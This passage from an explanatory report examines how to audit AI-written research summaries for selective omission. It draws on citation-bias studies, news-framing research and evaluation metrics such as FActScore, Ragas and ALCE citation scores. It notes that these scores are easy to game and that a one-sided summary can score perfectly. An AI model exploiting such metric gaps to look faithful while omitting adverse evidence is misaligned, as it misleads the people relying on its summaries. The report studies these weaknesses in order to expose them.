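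The ratio for a single topic can be much larger. Among eight major trials of the clot-dissolving drug tPA for stroke, authors cited positive trials more than three times as often as neutral ones and nearly ten times as often as negative ones, according to *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke*. With so few trials, one famous paper could account for much of the difference. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol* reports a ratio of 1.5 for papers that found the chemical harmful, and also reports that a few highly cited publications strongly influenced its analysis.

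The damage from selective citation depends on how many contrary results there are. Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, works through a simple case for unpublished studies, and the arithmetic is the same for uncited ones. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, each positive result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05), and each null result divides them by about 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.20). If the odds start out even, three positive and three null results make them about 38 to 1 in favour. Counting four more null results that nobody mentioned changes the odds to about 13 to 1 against.

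In the falls example, the same calculation still strongly favours the drug when all ten studies are included. Omitting the four null results would make the benefit look more consistent than it is but wouldn't reverse the conclusion about falls.

Human reference lists are also a poor standard for auditing AI, because a model could match the references in an expert's paper exactly and still miss most of the evidence. Gøtzsche describes a review of 1,523 trial reports, which found that the reports had cited fewer than a quarter of the earlier trials on their question. In another case, only seven of 44 later reports on a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the size of the typical one.

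### A simpler test for an auditor to copy

Greenberg's network took a great deal of reading. In 1987, Gøtzsche had used a method that needed less, on reports of trials that compared anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. For each report, he compared the share of cited trials that favoured the new drug with the share among all the trials its authors could have cited, which he took to be those published more than two years earlier. The cited trials were more favourable than the available evidence in 44 reports, less favourable in 22 and neutral in ten.

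If authors chose references without regard to results, about half the reports should fall on each side. A split as uneven as 44 to 22 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Gøtzsche and a colleague later applied the test to 38 review articles that recommended physical measures against dust mites for people with asthma. The selection of references was too favourable in 27, too unfavourable in one and neutral in ten.

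An auditor could do the same with AI summaries. In the falls example, 60% of the available studies found a benefit. All four studies cited in Summary 1 found one, so that summary counts as too favourable. Summary 2 cites two studies on each side and counts as slightly unfavourable, but no choice of four studies could have matched 60% exactly, which is another reason to test many summaries. The test covers only which studies are cited, so it would not detect that Summary 1 cites study C but omits the kidney injury.

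### Can software check citations?

Checking citations by hand is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public collection of labelled examples for biomedicine. Five students compared 3,063 citations with the 100 highly cited papers they referred to and found errors in 39.2%. That is more than double Baethge and Jergas's rate, partly because Sarol and colleagues also counted citations that didn't make clear what the paper was being cited for (13.6% of the total). Major errors made up 18.0%.

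The students often disagreed about the type of error. Before they reconciled their labels, their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best software scored 0.52 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights each category equally, so a tool can't score well by calling everything accurate. GPT-4 correctly labelled most of the accurate citations but scored 0.09 on the inaccurate ones, which made it nearly useless for finding errors.

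Results from 2026 are better, though they depend heavily on the test material. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, gave a small Qwen model extra training for the task. It scored 0.87 on SciFact, a standard set of short scientific claims paired with abstracts. On 222 real citations from leading journals, no method in the study scored above 0.53 overall, or above 0.30 on the citations that misrepresented their source. Before the extra training, the Qwen model labelled 87% of SciFact examples as supported. It accepted a claim about vitamin B12 deficiency although the abstract never mentioned vitamin B12.

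He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, improved citation checking by rewriting the citing sentence before checking it. GPT-5-mini cuts the sentence down to the part that the reference should support, then rephrases this part to begin with "The study" and state each assertion explicitly. The same model uses the rewritten claim to select up to ten relevant sentences from the full text of the source. A classifier then labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error.

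| Study | Labelled citations | Best automatic macro-F1 | Best macro-F1 with claims and evidence prepared by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarol and colleagues | 3,063, biomedicine | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Huang and colleagues | 222, leading journals | 0.53 | not tested |
| He and colleagues | 1,444, information science | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the fields and labels differ and He and colleagues tested on only 144 citations. Still, finding the right passage seems to be the main difficulty, since Sarol and colleagues' 2024 model, when given human-selected evidence, did about as well as the best 2026 model. In He and colleagues' experiments, the language model found 64% of the relevant sentences with the rewriting step, up from 50% without it. The whole process costs about one cent per citation. The models they tested were mostly cheap and given no examples, so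 stronger models may well do better.

Even a perfect version of the tool would miss omissions, which are the larger problem. The six detailed labels from He and colleagues run from "unrelated" to "accurate", and none covers a source that should have been cited but wasn't. The tool also retrieves only sentences that bear on the claim it is checking, so it would miss the omitted kidney injury in study C, as DeepTRACE's grids would.

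Another type of detector analyzes patterns of citation between papers. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes creating test cases for such a detector by adding unwarranted references, such as citations to collaborators' work or to unrelated fields, to half the papers in a computer science collection. A test for selective omission would instead require removing references that belonged there.

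### Where the method breaks down

Greenberg could classify a whole literature because the belief he studied was narrow, concerning one group of molecules in one disease. People ask AI systems broader questions, such as whether a drug is worth taking. The answer depends on the drug's benefits, harms, cost and alternatives, and an auditor would have to collect evidence on each separately. Greenberg also had an index to search, although he was limited to papers in English, whereas an auditor of a web-search agent has no complete index of the open web.

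Whether an audit finds bias can depend on how it classifies the sources. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* examined research on swimming pools and childhood asthma, and classified each paper both by its authors' stated conclusion and by its underlying data. It found citation bias when it used the conclusions but not when it used the data. After excluding reviews, commentaries and two studies of unusual design, it found some evidence of bias on both measures. An auditor who sorts sources by their abstracts could therefore reach a different verdict from one who reads the results tables. Doing both and reporting any disagreement would be sensible.

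A paper may also go uncited for a good reason, most obviously because it is weak. Quality doesn't seem to explain the general pattern, though. Gøtzsche found in 1987 that the trials authors cited were no better designed than the ones they ignored, and the most cited trial in the dust mite reviews had just seven patients per group. But a pattern across many papers can't show whether a particular omission was reasonable. The auditor has to judge the omitted study's quality, ideally before seeing whether the summary cites it.

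The age of sources can mislead auditors in the same way. Gøtzsche mentions a set of reviews of pneumococcal vaccines in which unsupportive trials were twice as likely to be cited as supportive ones. All seven trials from before 1980 were supportive and six of the seven later ones were not, so the reviewers may have preferred recent work rather than been biased against the vaccine. A search engine that favours new pages could produce the same pattern.

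Adjusting for a factor such as journal prestige can hide real bias. Jannot, Agoritsas and colleagues (2013), in *Citation bias favoring statistically significant studies was present in medical research*, compared citations to 458 studies on 89 questions. By Gøtzsche's account, studies with statistically significant results received twice as many citations as the others, but the difference vanished after an adjustment for journal prestige. If prestigious journals prefer significant results, however, such results gain citations partly by getting studies into those journals, and the adjustment removes that part of the bias. The same problem would arise if an auditor adjusted for a page's search ranking when the ranking favoured positive findings.

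It is also hard to know whether human authors had read the studies they left out. Gøtzsche used his two-year rule as a rough guide. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* assumes that authors were probably aware of a study if it appeared in the reference list of a paper they cited. Auditors with access to an AI system's logs can check whether the system accessed the studies it left out.

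## How does news research measure what a report leaves out?

Citation researchers can look up the studies an author ignored, but news researchers usually can't look up what a report left out, because articles rarely list their sources and no index records what an editor turned down. An auditor of a web-search agent faces much the same problem and can learn from how news researchers have worked around it.

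Much of this research starts from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it. Omissions can matter as much as what a frame includes, because readers can't easily weigh an interpretation they have never seen.

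Entman illustrates this with an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22% preferred it. Either number follows from the other, so an auditor checking for missing facts would find none in either version. Framing is therefore broader than selective omission, and a summary that passes a perfect omission audit could still influence readers through its wording.

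Entman also warns against counting positive and negative statements as if they were equally influential. A text can include a few contrary facts without challenging its dominant frame. For example, an AI summary might mention kidney injury only in half a clause at the end.

### Which stories, how much space, and what is said

*Media bias in presidential elections* (D'Alessio and Allen, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of bias. Gatekeeping bias is a preference for running stories from one party, coverage bias concerns how much space each party gets, and statement bias concerns how favourable the coverage is. A summary of the falls trials could show any of them. It might cite only studies that found a benefit (gatekeeping), mention the null results but give them only half a sentence (coverage), or give the null results equal space but call them "inconclusive" (statement).

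These biases can point in different directions. During the 2008 US presidential campaign, Barack Obama received disproportionate front-page coverage. Yet in one count of television news, 72% of statements about him were negative, compared with 57% of those about John McCain, according to Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced*. The two findings come from different media, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but an auditor who measured only space or only tone would have missed one of them.

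D'Alessio and Allen pooled 59 studies of presidential campaigns since 1948. They found no significant bias in newspapers and almost none in news magazines. Television network news showed small coverage and statement biases, which they thought were probably insubstantial. Their conclusion about gatekeeping, the choice of which stories to run, is the hardest to trust because it depends on knowing which stories an outlet could have run.

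### The stories that never ran

Anyone can collect the stories that a programme broadcast, but outsiders can't list the ones its editors rejected. The political scientist Tim Groeling calls this the problem of the "unobserved population". If eight out of ten stories about a president are bad news, the editors may be hostile, or most of the news available to them may have been bad.

Groeling studied a case where all the items that could have been reported were known. ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News all conducted their own presidential approval polls, so he could compare the polls they took with those they reported on their evening news programmes between January 1997 and February 2008. As Scientific American reports, CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise, but 33% more likely to report a drop than a rise for George W. Bush. Fox's *Special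 Report* showed the opposite pattern, being 67% less likely to report a rise than a fall for Clinton and 36% more likely to report a rise than a fall for Bush. The statistical strength of the results varied between networks, and the Fox figures come from the most tightly controlled of Groeling's three models.

The design is clever because the networks certainly knew about their own polls, and because a number, not a coder's opinion, determined whether each poll was good news. Including a president from each party also rules out a general preference for bad news, which would have affected both men in the same way. An audit of an AI summary can use the pages that the agent fetched in place of the in-house polls. It would miss any studies that the agent's search never found, just as Groeling's data couldn't show whether a network neglected other organisations' polls.

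Researchers can also use news agency stories as a baseline. *Fair and Balanced?* describes how Baum and Groeling (2008) tracked whether stories from agencies such as Reuters were later published. Where no list of available stories exists, researchers can build a substitute by pooling what many outlets covered.

Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda*, measured selective coverage in six years of vaccine news from nearly all Italian outlets. They assumed that if one outlet covered an event, the others could have covered it too. Software then classed each event as adverse, neutral or positive for vaccination. Outlets that fact-checkers rated as questionable favoured adverse events. Most reliable outlets were roughly balanced, with a slight preference for positive events. However, a small group of strongly pro-science reliable outlets reported many positive events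 and few adverse ones, so a reliable outlet can evidently be as selective as a questionable one.

### Comparing articles about the same event

In *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024) apply the pooling idea to individual statements. They collect articles about one event from outlets with different political leanings, split them into sentences and pool the sentences. A model then selects the sentences that are important to the event. Finally, the program checks each article for each important sentence, or one with a similar meaning, and lists those that are missing. An article's omissions are *I* − *d*, where *I* is the set of important statements about the event and *d* is the set of statements in the article.

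To train the model, the researchers gathered articles published by 41 outlets between December 2019 and January 2021 and picked 82 controversial events. One faculty member and nine doctoral students read an article about each event from an outlet with little bias, such as Reuters, and then rated groups of similar statements from "very important" to "not very important". The researchers kept a group's rating only if at least three people had rated it and at least 75% of them agreed, which left 3,346 examples.

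Their best model separated "very important" statements from the rest with 89.7% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.887. About 64% of the labels were "very important", so always choosing that label would be about 64% accurate. A smaller model that saw only the statement did no better, at 62%, but reached 85% when it also saw the first 100 words of a neutral article about the event. Importance apparently depends on context that the statement doesn't contain. The best model's accuracy was only 73% when it had to distinguish "very", "kind of" and "not very" important statements.

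These scores measure how well the model judges importance, not how well the whole program finds omissions. They may also overstate the model's ability, because the agreement rule removed the statements that people disagreed about, which are probably the ones where an accusation of cherry-picking would be disputed.

Jaradat and colleagues tested the complete program less directly. They ran it on 2,453 other events, counted the important statements missing from each outlet's articles, and compared the averages with two organisations' ratings of the outlets' bias. The correlations, 0.28 and 0.32, were not statistically significant. Outlets rated left-wing lacked 15.1 important statements on average, right-wing outlets 8.9 and centrist outlets 8.4, though the centrist group contained only two outlets.

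If even the centrist outlets lacked eight important statements per article, most of what the program counts is probably ordinary shortening. An outlet that writes short articles or covers complicated events will leave out more statements. The count also doesn't show which side the omissions favor. In the falls example, the two AI summaries together report six findings: the benefits in studies A, B, C and D and the null results in G and H. Summary 1 leaves out the two null results and Summary 2 leaves out the benefits in C and D, so each scores two omissions, although only Summary 1 left out unfavorable results.

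### Other ways to define a missing fact

In *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection*, Lin, Li and Wong (2023) look for stakeholders whose side of the story is missing, rather than for missing sentences. They took 300 Chinese-language articles about COVID-19 from outlets in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore and grouped them into 100 sets of three, each about the same event. They counted an omission when two articles in a set included a stakeholder, such as an official, an expert or an ordinary citizen, and the third didn't. One set covered online criticism of a cheerful children's song about a Wuhan field hospital, and one of its three articles left out the composer's reply.

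It is easier to recognise that a report leaves out people than that it leaves out how important something is. Two annotators agreed moderately well on omission and two related kinds of bias (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Software did worse, with an F1 of 0.52 for omissions even when it was given sentences from the other articles. GPT-3.5 sometimes returned a request for more context instead of an answer, which was arguably the right response.

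Lin, Li and Wong define omission as ignoring information that tends to disprove an article's claims, but the annotators look for a missing stakeholder, who might well have agreed with the article. They could also miss an omission when an article quotes every stakeholder but leaves out the most damaging thing one of them said.

Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *What's in the News?*, propose tracing text from one article to the next, because journalists often reuse agency reports and earlier coverage without saying so. Their system would arrange articles about an event in chronological order, match paraphrased paragraphs, and show which parts of an earlier article a later one reused and which it dropped. If a reporter used the second and fourth paragraphs of an agency report, they probably saw the third. The system would therefore partly solve the problem of the unobserved population,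 which is that researchers can't see what material a reporter had to choose from, at least for omissions within a source.

Zhukova and colleagues present the system only as a concept and report no test of it. Summaries that cite their sources should be easier to handle than news because their references identify which earlier texts to compare. This mostly removes the need to guess where a paragraph came from, which is the hard part with news.

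*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses omissions as a clue that a post is misinformation. Its system, OmiGraph, compares the post with similar news from the previous three days. A language model checks pairs of passages for things the post omitted and suggests why they were left out. A second model combines these suggestions with ordinary signs of misinformation to label the post real or fake.

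They also had a language model sort the omissions in 500 English and 500 Chinese items, which produced eight types. The table uses invented examples for a summary of the falls drug.

| Type of omission | What is missing | Example of an omitted fact |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Background | The trials enrolled only women over 80 |
| Complexity | Complications | The drug worked in nursing homes but not in private homes |
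| Comparative | Data for comparison | Exercise classes prevented as many falls |
| Impact | Possible consequences | Wider use would fill the local kidney clinics |
| Accountability | Who is responsible | The manufacturer knew about the kidney injuries before launch |
| Severity | How serious a risk is | Some of the injured patients needed dialysis |
| Stakeholder | Other viewpoints | Kidney specialists oppose routine use |
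| Political context | Political motives | The minister promoting the drug faces an election |

The types overlap, and a model's sorting of two news collections is not a complete theory of omission, but they could still remind an auditor what to look for. Misinformation omitted comparisons and other viewpoints more often than real news did, while real news more often left out complexity. Misinformation was less likely to leave out severity or blame, presumably because its purpose is often to frighten people or accuse someone. An auditor who looked only for omitted harms would miss a summary that exaggerates a harm by leaving out the comparison.

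Adding OmiGraph to BERT, a standard language model, improved the detection of misinformation in English posts, raising the macro-F1 score from 0.711 to 0.753. But this doesn't show that the omissions it found were real, because the score was still 0.734 to 0.742 when Wang and colleagues removed the news articles and had a language model imagine what a post might have left out. Imagined omissions therefore produced 55% to 73% of the improvement. That may be fine for detecting misinformation, but an auditor who accuses a summary of omitting something needs to be able to produce the source.

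### How often models frame the news

All of these methods look at what people wrote. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) instead examined 15,499 news summaries by 27 AI systems, most of them single sentences condensing a BBC article. They labelled each summary "framed" or "not framed", depending on whether it presented the event through a recognisable interpretation. In one example, the human summary said a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while the AI summary said a growing scandal had hit the country.

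Three OpenAI models voted on each label. An expert in framing also labelled 320 summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure, and agreed fairly well with the models (0.616 on the same scale). The expert labelled as framed 77.8% of the summaries that the models voted "framed" and 16.3% of those they voted "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for the models' errors by counting each "framed" vote as 0.778 of a framed summary and each "not framed" vote as 0.163, then averaging.

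After this correction, about 53% of the human summaries of political news were framed, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded that rate. For health and science, the human rate was 31%, which many of the larger models also exceeded. Extra training on BBC summaries lowered a model's rate by 8 to 19 percentage points, which suggests that framing is partly a learned tendency that training can change.

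The correction assumes that the voting models make the same errors on every system and topic. If they are more likely to label fluent writing as framed, the gap between large and small models would look bigger than it is. Framed summaries were also longer on average. The systems are now old, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 among the newest.

The larger difficulty for an audit of omission is that the label "framed" covers more than selective omission. A summary also counts as framed if it uses a loaded word or assigns blame. The South African example combines omission with loaded language, dropping the species and the study and adding "scandal". Pastorino and Moosavi show that capable models often interpret the news more than BBC journalists do, but they do not show how much of this comes from leaving facts out, or which side it favours.

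### Can models spot a misleading preview?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) test omission more directly in *What's Left Unsaid?*, which studies the headline and picture that people see on social media before clicking. Such a preview can mislead even if nothing in it is false. In one case, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article describes public concern about aggressive operations that affected ordinary immigrants.

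The MM-Misleading collection contains 6,000 news previews, half of them misleading. To label them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each separately wrote down what a reader would understand from the preview alone and then from the whole article, and judged whether the difference changed the meaning of the event. The researchers kept only the previews on which both models agreed. Human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the labels they checked.

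They then gave several open models the preview and the full article and asked whether the preview was misleading. The table's last column shows the false-alarm rate, the share of sound previews that a model flagged as misleading. "Thinking" models reason at length before answering.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Sound previews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
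| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79% | 40% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 58% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 19% |
| OMGuard (Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training) | 88% | 16% |

The smaller models mostly missed the omissions, although they were given the whole article. Reasoning helped the small Qwen model catch more, but it also led to many more false alarms. The large Qwen model caught the same share of misleading previews with reasoning as without it, and flagged nearly five times as many sound ones.

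False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where half of the previews are misleading. If only 100 in 1,000 were misleading, the small thinking model would catch 71 of them and wrongly flag about 288 others, so only one flag in five would be correct. About 38% of OMGuard's flags would be correct, as would about 68% of those from the large Qwen model without reasoning. The test also kept only previews on which both labelling models agreed. This removed ambiguous cases, so previews in practice are probably harder to classify.

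Missing background accounted for 67% of the misleading cases. The need for brevity doesn't justify many of these omissions, since OMGuard found and repaired 75% of the misleading previews while adding at most three words to the headline. The collection excluded previews that no rewritten headline could fix, often because the picture was the problem. When the researchers told a model only that a preview was misleading, without explaining what was missing, the success rate fell to 17%. An audit that gives a summary a low score without naming the missing facts may help just as little.

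Li and colleagues' method compares a preview with its own article to test whether the preview leaves out something the article contains. If the information is missing from both, the method would treat the preview as sound.

### Where the comparisons fail

Pooling has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it can't reveal an omission that every outlet shares. According to Entman, American news before the Gulf War offered two responses to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now and probably war later. Political leaders tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation, so it hardly appeared in the news. A researcher who pooled the coverage would have found plenty of disagreement but no sign that an option was missing. Elizabeth Skewes, who studied reporters on presidential campaigns, described to Scientific American a "tendency for everybody to start seeing the story the same way".

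In the falls example, neither summary mentions the kidney injury in study C, so the injury never enters the pool and neither summary loses a point for omitting it. Asking more chatbots might not help, because Alemohammad and colleagues found that models from different companies largely favour the same papers.

Importance ratings have a related problem. Jaradat and colleagues' ten raters worked in the same university lab, and although they came from varied backgrounds and didn't see the outlets' names, another group might have chosen different facts. They had also just read one outlet's neutral account of the event, which may have made facts missing from that account seem less important. If so, the model would have learned to miss those facts. The matching step also adds errors. If an article words a fact unusually and the program doesn't recognise it, the program wrongly records an omission.

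Several of these studies also use an outlet's reputation as a proxy for what it published. Zhukova and colleagues' system would first label every Fox News article right-wing and check its paragraphs only later. Jaradat and colleagues used outlet ratings to judge whether their program worked. But Galeazzi and colleagues found that such ratings mostly reflect how outlets tell a story and are less accurate about which events they choose to cover. This makes the weak correlations in Jaradat and colleagues' test hard to interpret, because even a program that found every omission might disagree with ratings that measure omissions poorly. An auditor would be taking the same shortcut by sorting a summary's sources into "industry" and "independent" without reading their findings.

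Results can also change with the definition of bias. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans and four language models rated news articles on a six-point scale. Each person received one of several definitions for each category of bias. For "context bias", the definition concerned either the omission of relevant facts, unequal treatment of sources, or needless emotional detail. Switching between these definitions moved people's average rating by at most 0.21 points, but the models' ratings by 0.71 to 0.78 points. The models reported almost the same confidence whatever they answered, so a researcher would have seen no sign of the shift in their output. Longer definitions with more examples had no significant effect on people's ratings of context bias.

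A more basic problem was that people disagreed about context bias. Even with the same definition, agreement was only 0.18, compared with 0.56 for political bias. This may be because the raters saw each article without any other coverage of the event, so those given the omission definition had to guess what was missing. Lin, Li and Wong's annotators, who had three articles side by side, agreed much more. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different statistics and Lin, Li and Wong's annotators were trained. Still, anyone asked whether a summary omits something, human or model, should have the evidence to compare it with.

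## Why can a one-sided summary pass every faithfulness and citation check?

Developers who test retrieval-augmented systems usually have the source documents, whereas news researchers have to guess what the writer could choose from. But the developers' standard scores measure only whether the documents support each statement in the summary, so a finding that the summary omits has no effect on the score.

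### Splitting a text into claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts and checked each fact against the English Wikipedia. The score is the share of a biography's facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies the system agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. Splitting sentences into facts matters because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. An automated version retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. The best variant of this method for each system came within two percentage points of the human result.

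The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the sources don't conflict. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. They roughly hold for biographies but not for contested evidence. In the falls example, study A supports the claim that the drug prevents falls and study G doesn't, and the formula has no rule for handling the conflict. Min and colleagues say the score is unsuitable for debatable facts or for sources that often conflict, and may not suit human writing that deceives by implication.

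The paper also says that its metric measures precision, not recall. Its example is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the succession but not how she regained it and became queen.

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to retrieval-augmented generation. A language model splits the answer into short statements, then, in a second prompt, judges whether each can be inferred from the retrieved passages. Faithfulness is the number of supported statements divided by the total. The toolkit's current documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, keeps this formula, though users can now have a small classifier check the statements. In its worked example, the source gives Einstein's birth date as 14 March 1879, and the answer says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. One of the two statements is supported, so the answer scores 0.5.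 An answer that left out the date would have scored 1.

Ragas also has an answer relevance score, which Es and colleagues say penalises incomplete answers. A language model reads the answer and writes questions that the answer might address, and the score is the average similarity between those questions and the user's. Summary 1, which reports only the benefits in studies A to D, would probably prompt questions such as "Does the drug prevent falls?" and score well. An answer counts as complete under this score if it addresses the question, no matter how much evidence it omits.

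DeepEval's *Faithfulness* describes another toolkit's looser rule, which counts a claim as truthful if it doesn't contradict anything in the retrieved text. Ambiguous claims also count as faithful unless the user changes a default setting. (According to the page's list of common questions, a true claim absent from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, but that doesn't follow from the no-contradiction rule.) The software can extract a list of facts from the retrieved text, as an evidence inventory would require, but it uses the list only to check the answer's claims. In a newer mode, a specialised model answers three questions about what the summary states.

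The supported-claims formula also appears outside the toolkits, in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which lists it as relevant to explainability and transparency.

### Entailment and citation scores

Other evaluators check whole sentences without splitting them. In *PrefixNLI* (2025), a model called MiniCheck tests whether the entire source document entails each sentence of a summary. The faithfulness score is the share of entailed sentences.

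A contradiction would lower a summary's faithfulness score, but an omitted finding rarely contradicts what remains. Suppose a summary says "Study C found fewer falls" and omits "Some patients in study C had kidney injuries." An entailment model would label the pair neutral, because the omitted sentence neither follows from the summary nor conflicts with it. *Beware of deception* (2023), which trained a detector of half-truths using categories from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that text about what a political claim had hidden also often came out as neutral.

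Citation scores are stricter about where the support comes from. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE with two of them:

- **Citation recall** gives a sentence 1 if it has at least one citation and the passages it cites, joined together, entail it. Otherwise the sentence gets 0. The score is the average over sentences.
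- **Citation precision** gives a citation 1 if its sentence passed the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone doesn't entail the sentence and the other cited passages still entail it without that one. The score is the average over citations.

Suppose a summary contains the sentence "The drug reduced falls in studies A and B", with citations to A, B and D. The three cited passages together support the sentence, so its citation recall is 1. Removing A or B would break that support, so both citations count as relevant. Study D adds no support, so citation precision is 2/3.

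Citation recall is the share of a summary's sentences that are supported by their own citations, though the name suggests the share of relevant sources that the summary cites. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines it this way. A summary that cites one of ten relevant studies can therefore get a perfect score. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a citation recall of 54.8 out of 100 for a tool that adds citations to finished answers, but that score doesn't measure how many relevant passages went uncited.

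Gao and colleagues knew that the two scores were easy to game. They tried a program that copies the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result as the source. It scored 98.7% on both, while ChatGPT scored 73.6% on citation recall. The program did worse than ChatGPT on a separate score for correctness, which counts how many of the known correct answers appear in the text. It got 18.9%, and ChatGPT got 40.4%.

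In one experiment, researchers had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ambiguous factual questions, this raised citation recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, but correctness barely changed, going from 40.4% to 40.2%. On open-ended questions, citation recall rose from 51.1% to 69.3%, while the share of expected claims in the answers fell from 12.0% to 11.4%. Human raters agreed that the citations had improved. The models date from 2023, but the experiment is still a warning that choosing answers for their citations doesn't make them more complete.

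### The two summaries of the falls drug

Summary 1 reports the benefits in studies A, B, C and D. Summary 2 reports the benefits in A and B and the null results in G and H. If each sentence cites the study it describes, the scores are as follows:

| Score | What it divides | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (FActScore, Ragas) | Supported claims ÷ claims in the summary | 4/4 | 4/4 |
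| Faithfulness (DeepEval) | Claims that contradict no retrieved fact ÷ claims in the summary | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Entailment score | Sentences that the sources entail ÷ sentences | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Citation recall | Sentences that their own citations entail ÷ sentences | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Citation precision | Citations that aren't irrelevant ÷ citations | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| *For comparison: adverse facts reported* | *Adverse facts stated ÷ adverse facts in the inventory* | *0/5* | *2/5* |

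Both summaries score 1.0 on every check, though Summary 1 omits all the adverse evidence. Using a better language model as the checker wouldn't help, because these scores are correct.

The worse summary can score higher. Suppose Summary 1 had a fifth sentence that reported the kidney injury in study C but mistakenly called it kidney failure. Its faithfulness would drop to 4/5, though readers would learn that the drug might harm their kidneys. A developer who kept whichever version scored higher would keep the one that doesn't mention kidneys.

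Citation recall and DeepEval would score a broader claim differently. If Summary 1 said "The drug prevents falls" and cited A to D, citation recall would test the sentence against only those four studies, and it would probably pass. DeepEval would test it against everything the search retrieved. Studies G to J contradict the sentence, so it should fail. DeepEval's looser rule works better here, but only if the search found those studies and the summary generalises. Summary 1 avoids the contradiction because it reports only individual results.

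Dejl and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with an answer that presents only one side of conflicting evidence, and they propose coverage scores to address it.

### Formula 1, where every fact is known

Few subjects have a complete list of the facts that matter. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 racing, where a program can derive such a list from public timing data. For a decision about tyres, the list contains the number of stops, the laps on which the driver stopped, the changes of tyre type and the finishing position.

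Six models received the data behind such decisions and explained them in English, Spanish or Portuguese. A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program checked them against the data. Precision is the share of claims that the data supports, and coverage is the share of listed facts that the explanation states correctly. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), which is low if either is low. These are the results in Portuguese:

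| Model | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

In Portuguese, five of the six models looked accurate while leaving out about half of the important facts. Precision alone would have ranked all five above Claude, which left out little and had the best combined score for precision and coverage. Grok ranked first on precision and last on the combined score, but this reversal is a less robust finding. Grok led GPT-5.5 on precision by only 0.001, and the five lowest combined scores are within 0.04 of each other. In English, Grok covered 0.84 of the facts and had the best combined score.

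Santillana tested whether five models would include more facts in English if the prompt told them to state every fact the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, mostly because Grok dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Without Grok, the average fell only from about 0.55 to 0.52, and coverage improved for two of the five models. Precision rose for four models and held steady for Grok, so an evaluator who tracked only precision would have concluded that the new prompt worked better.

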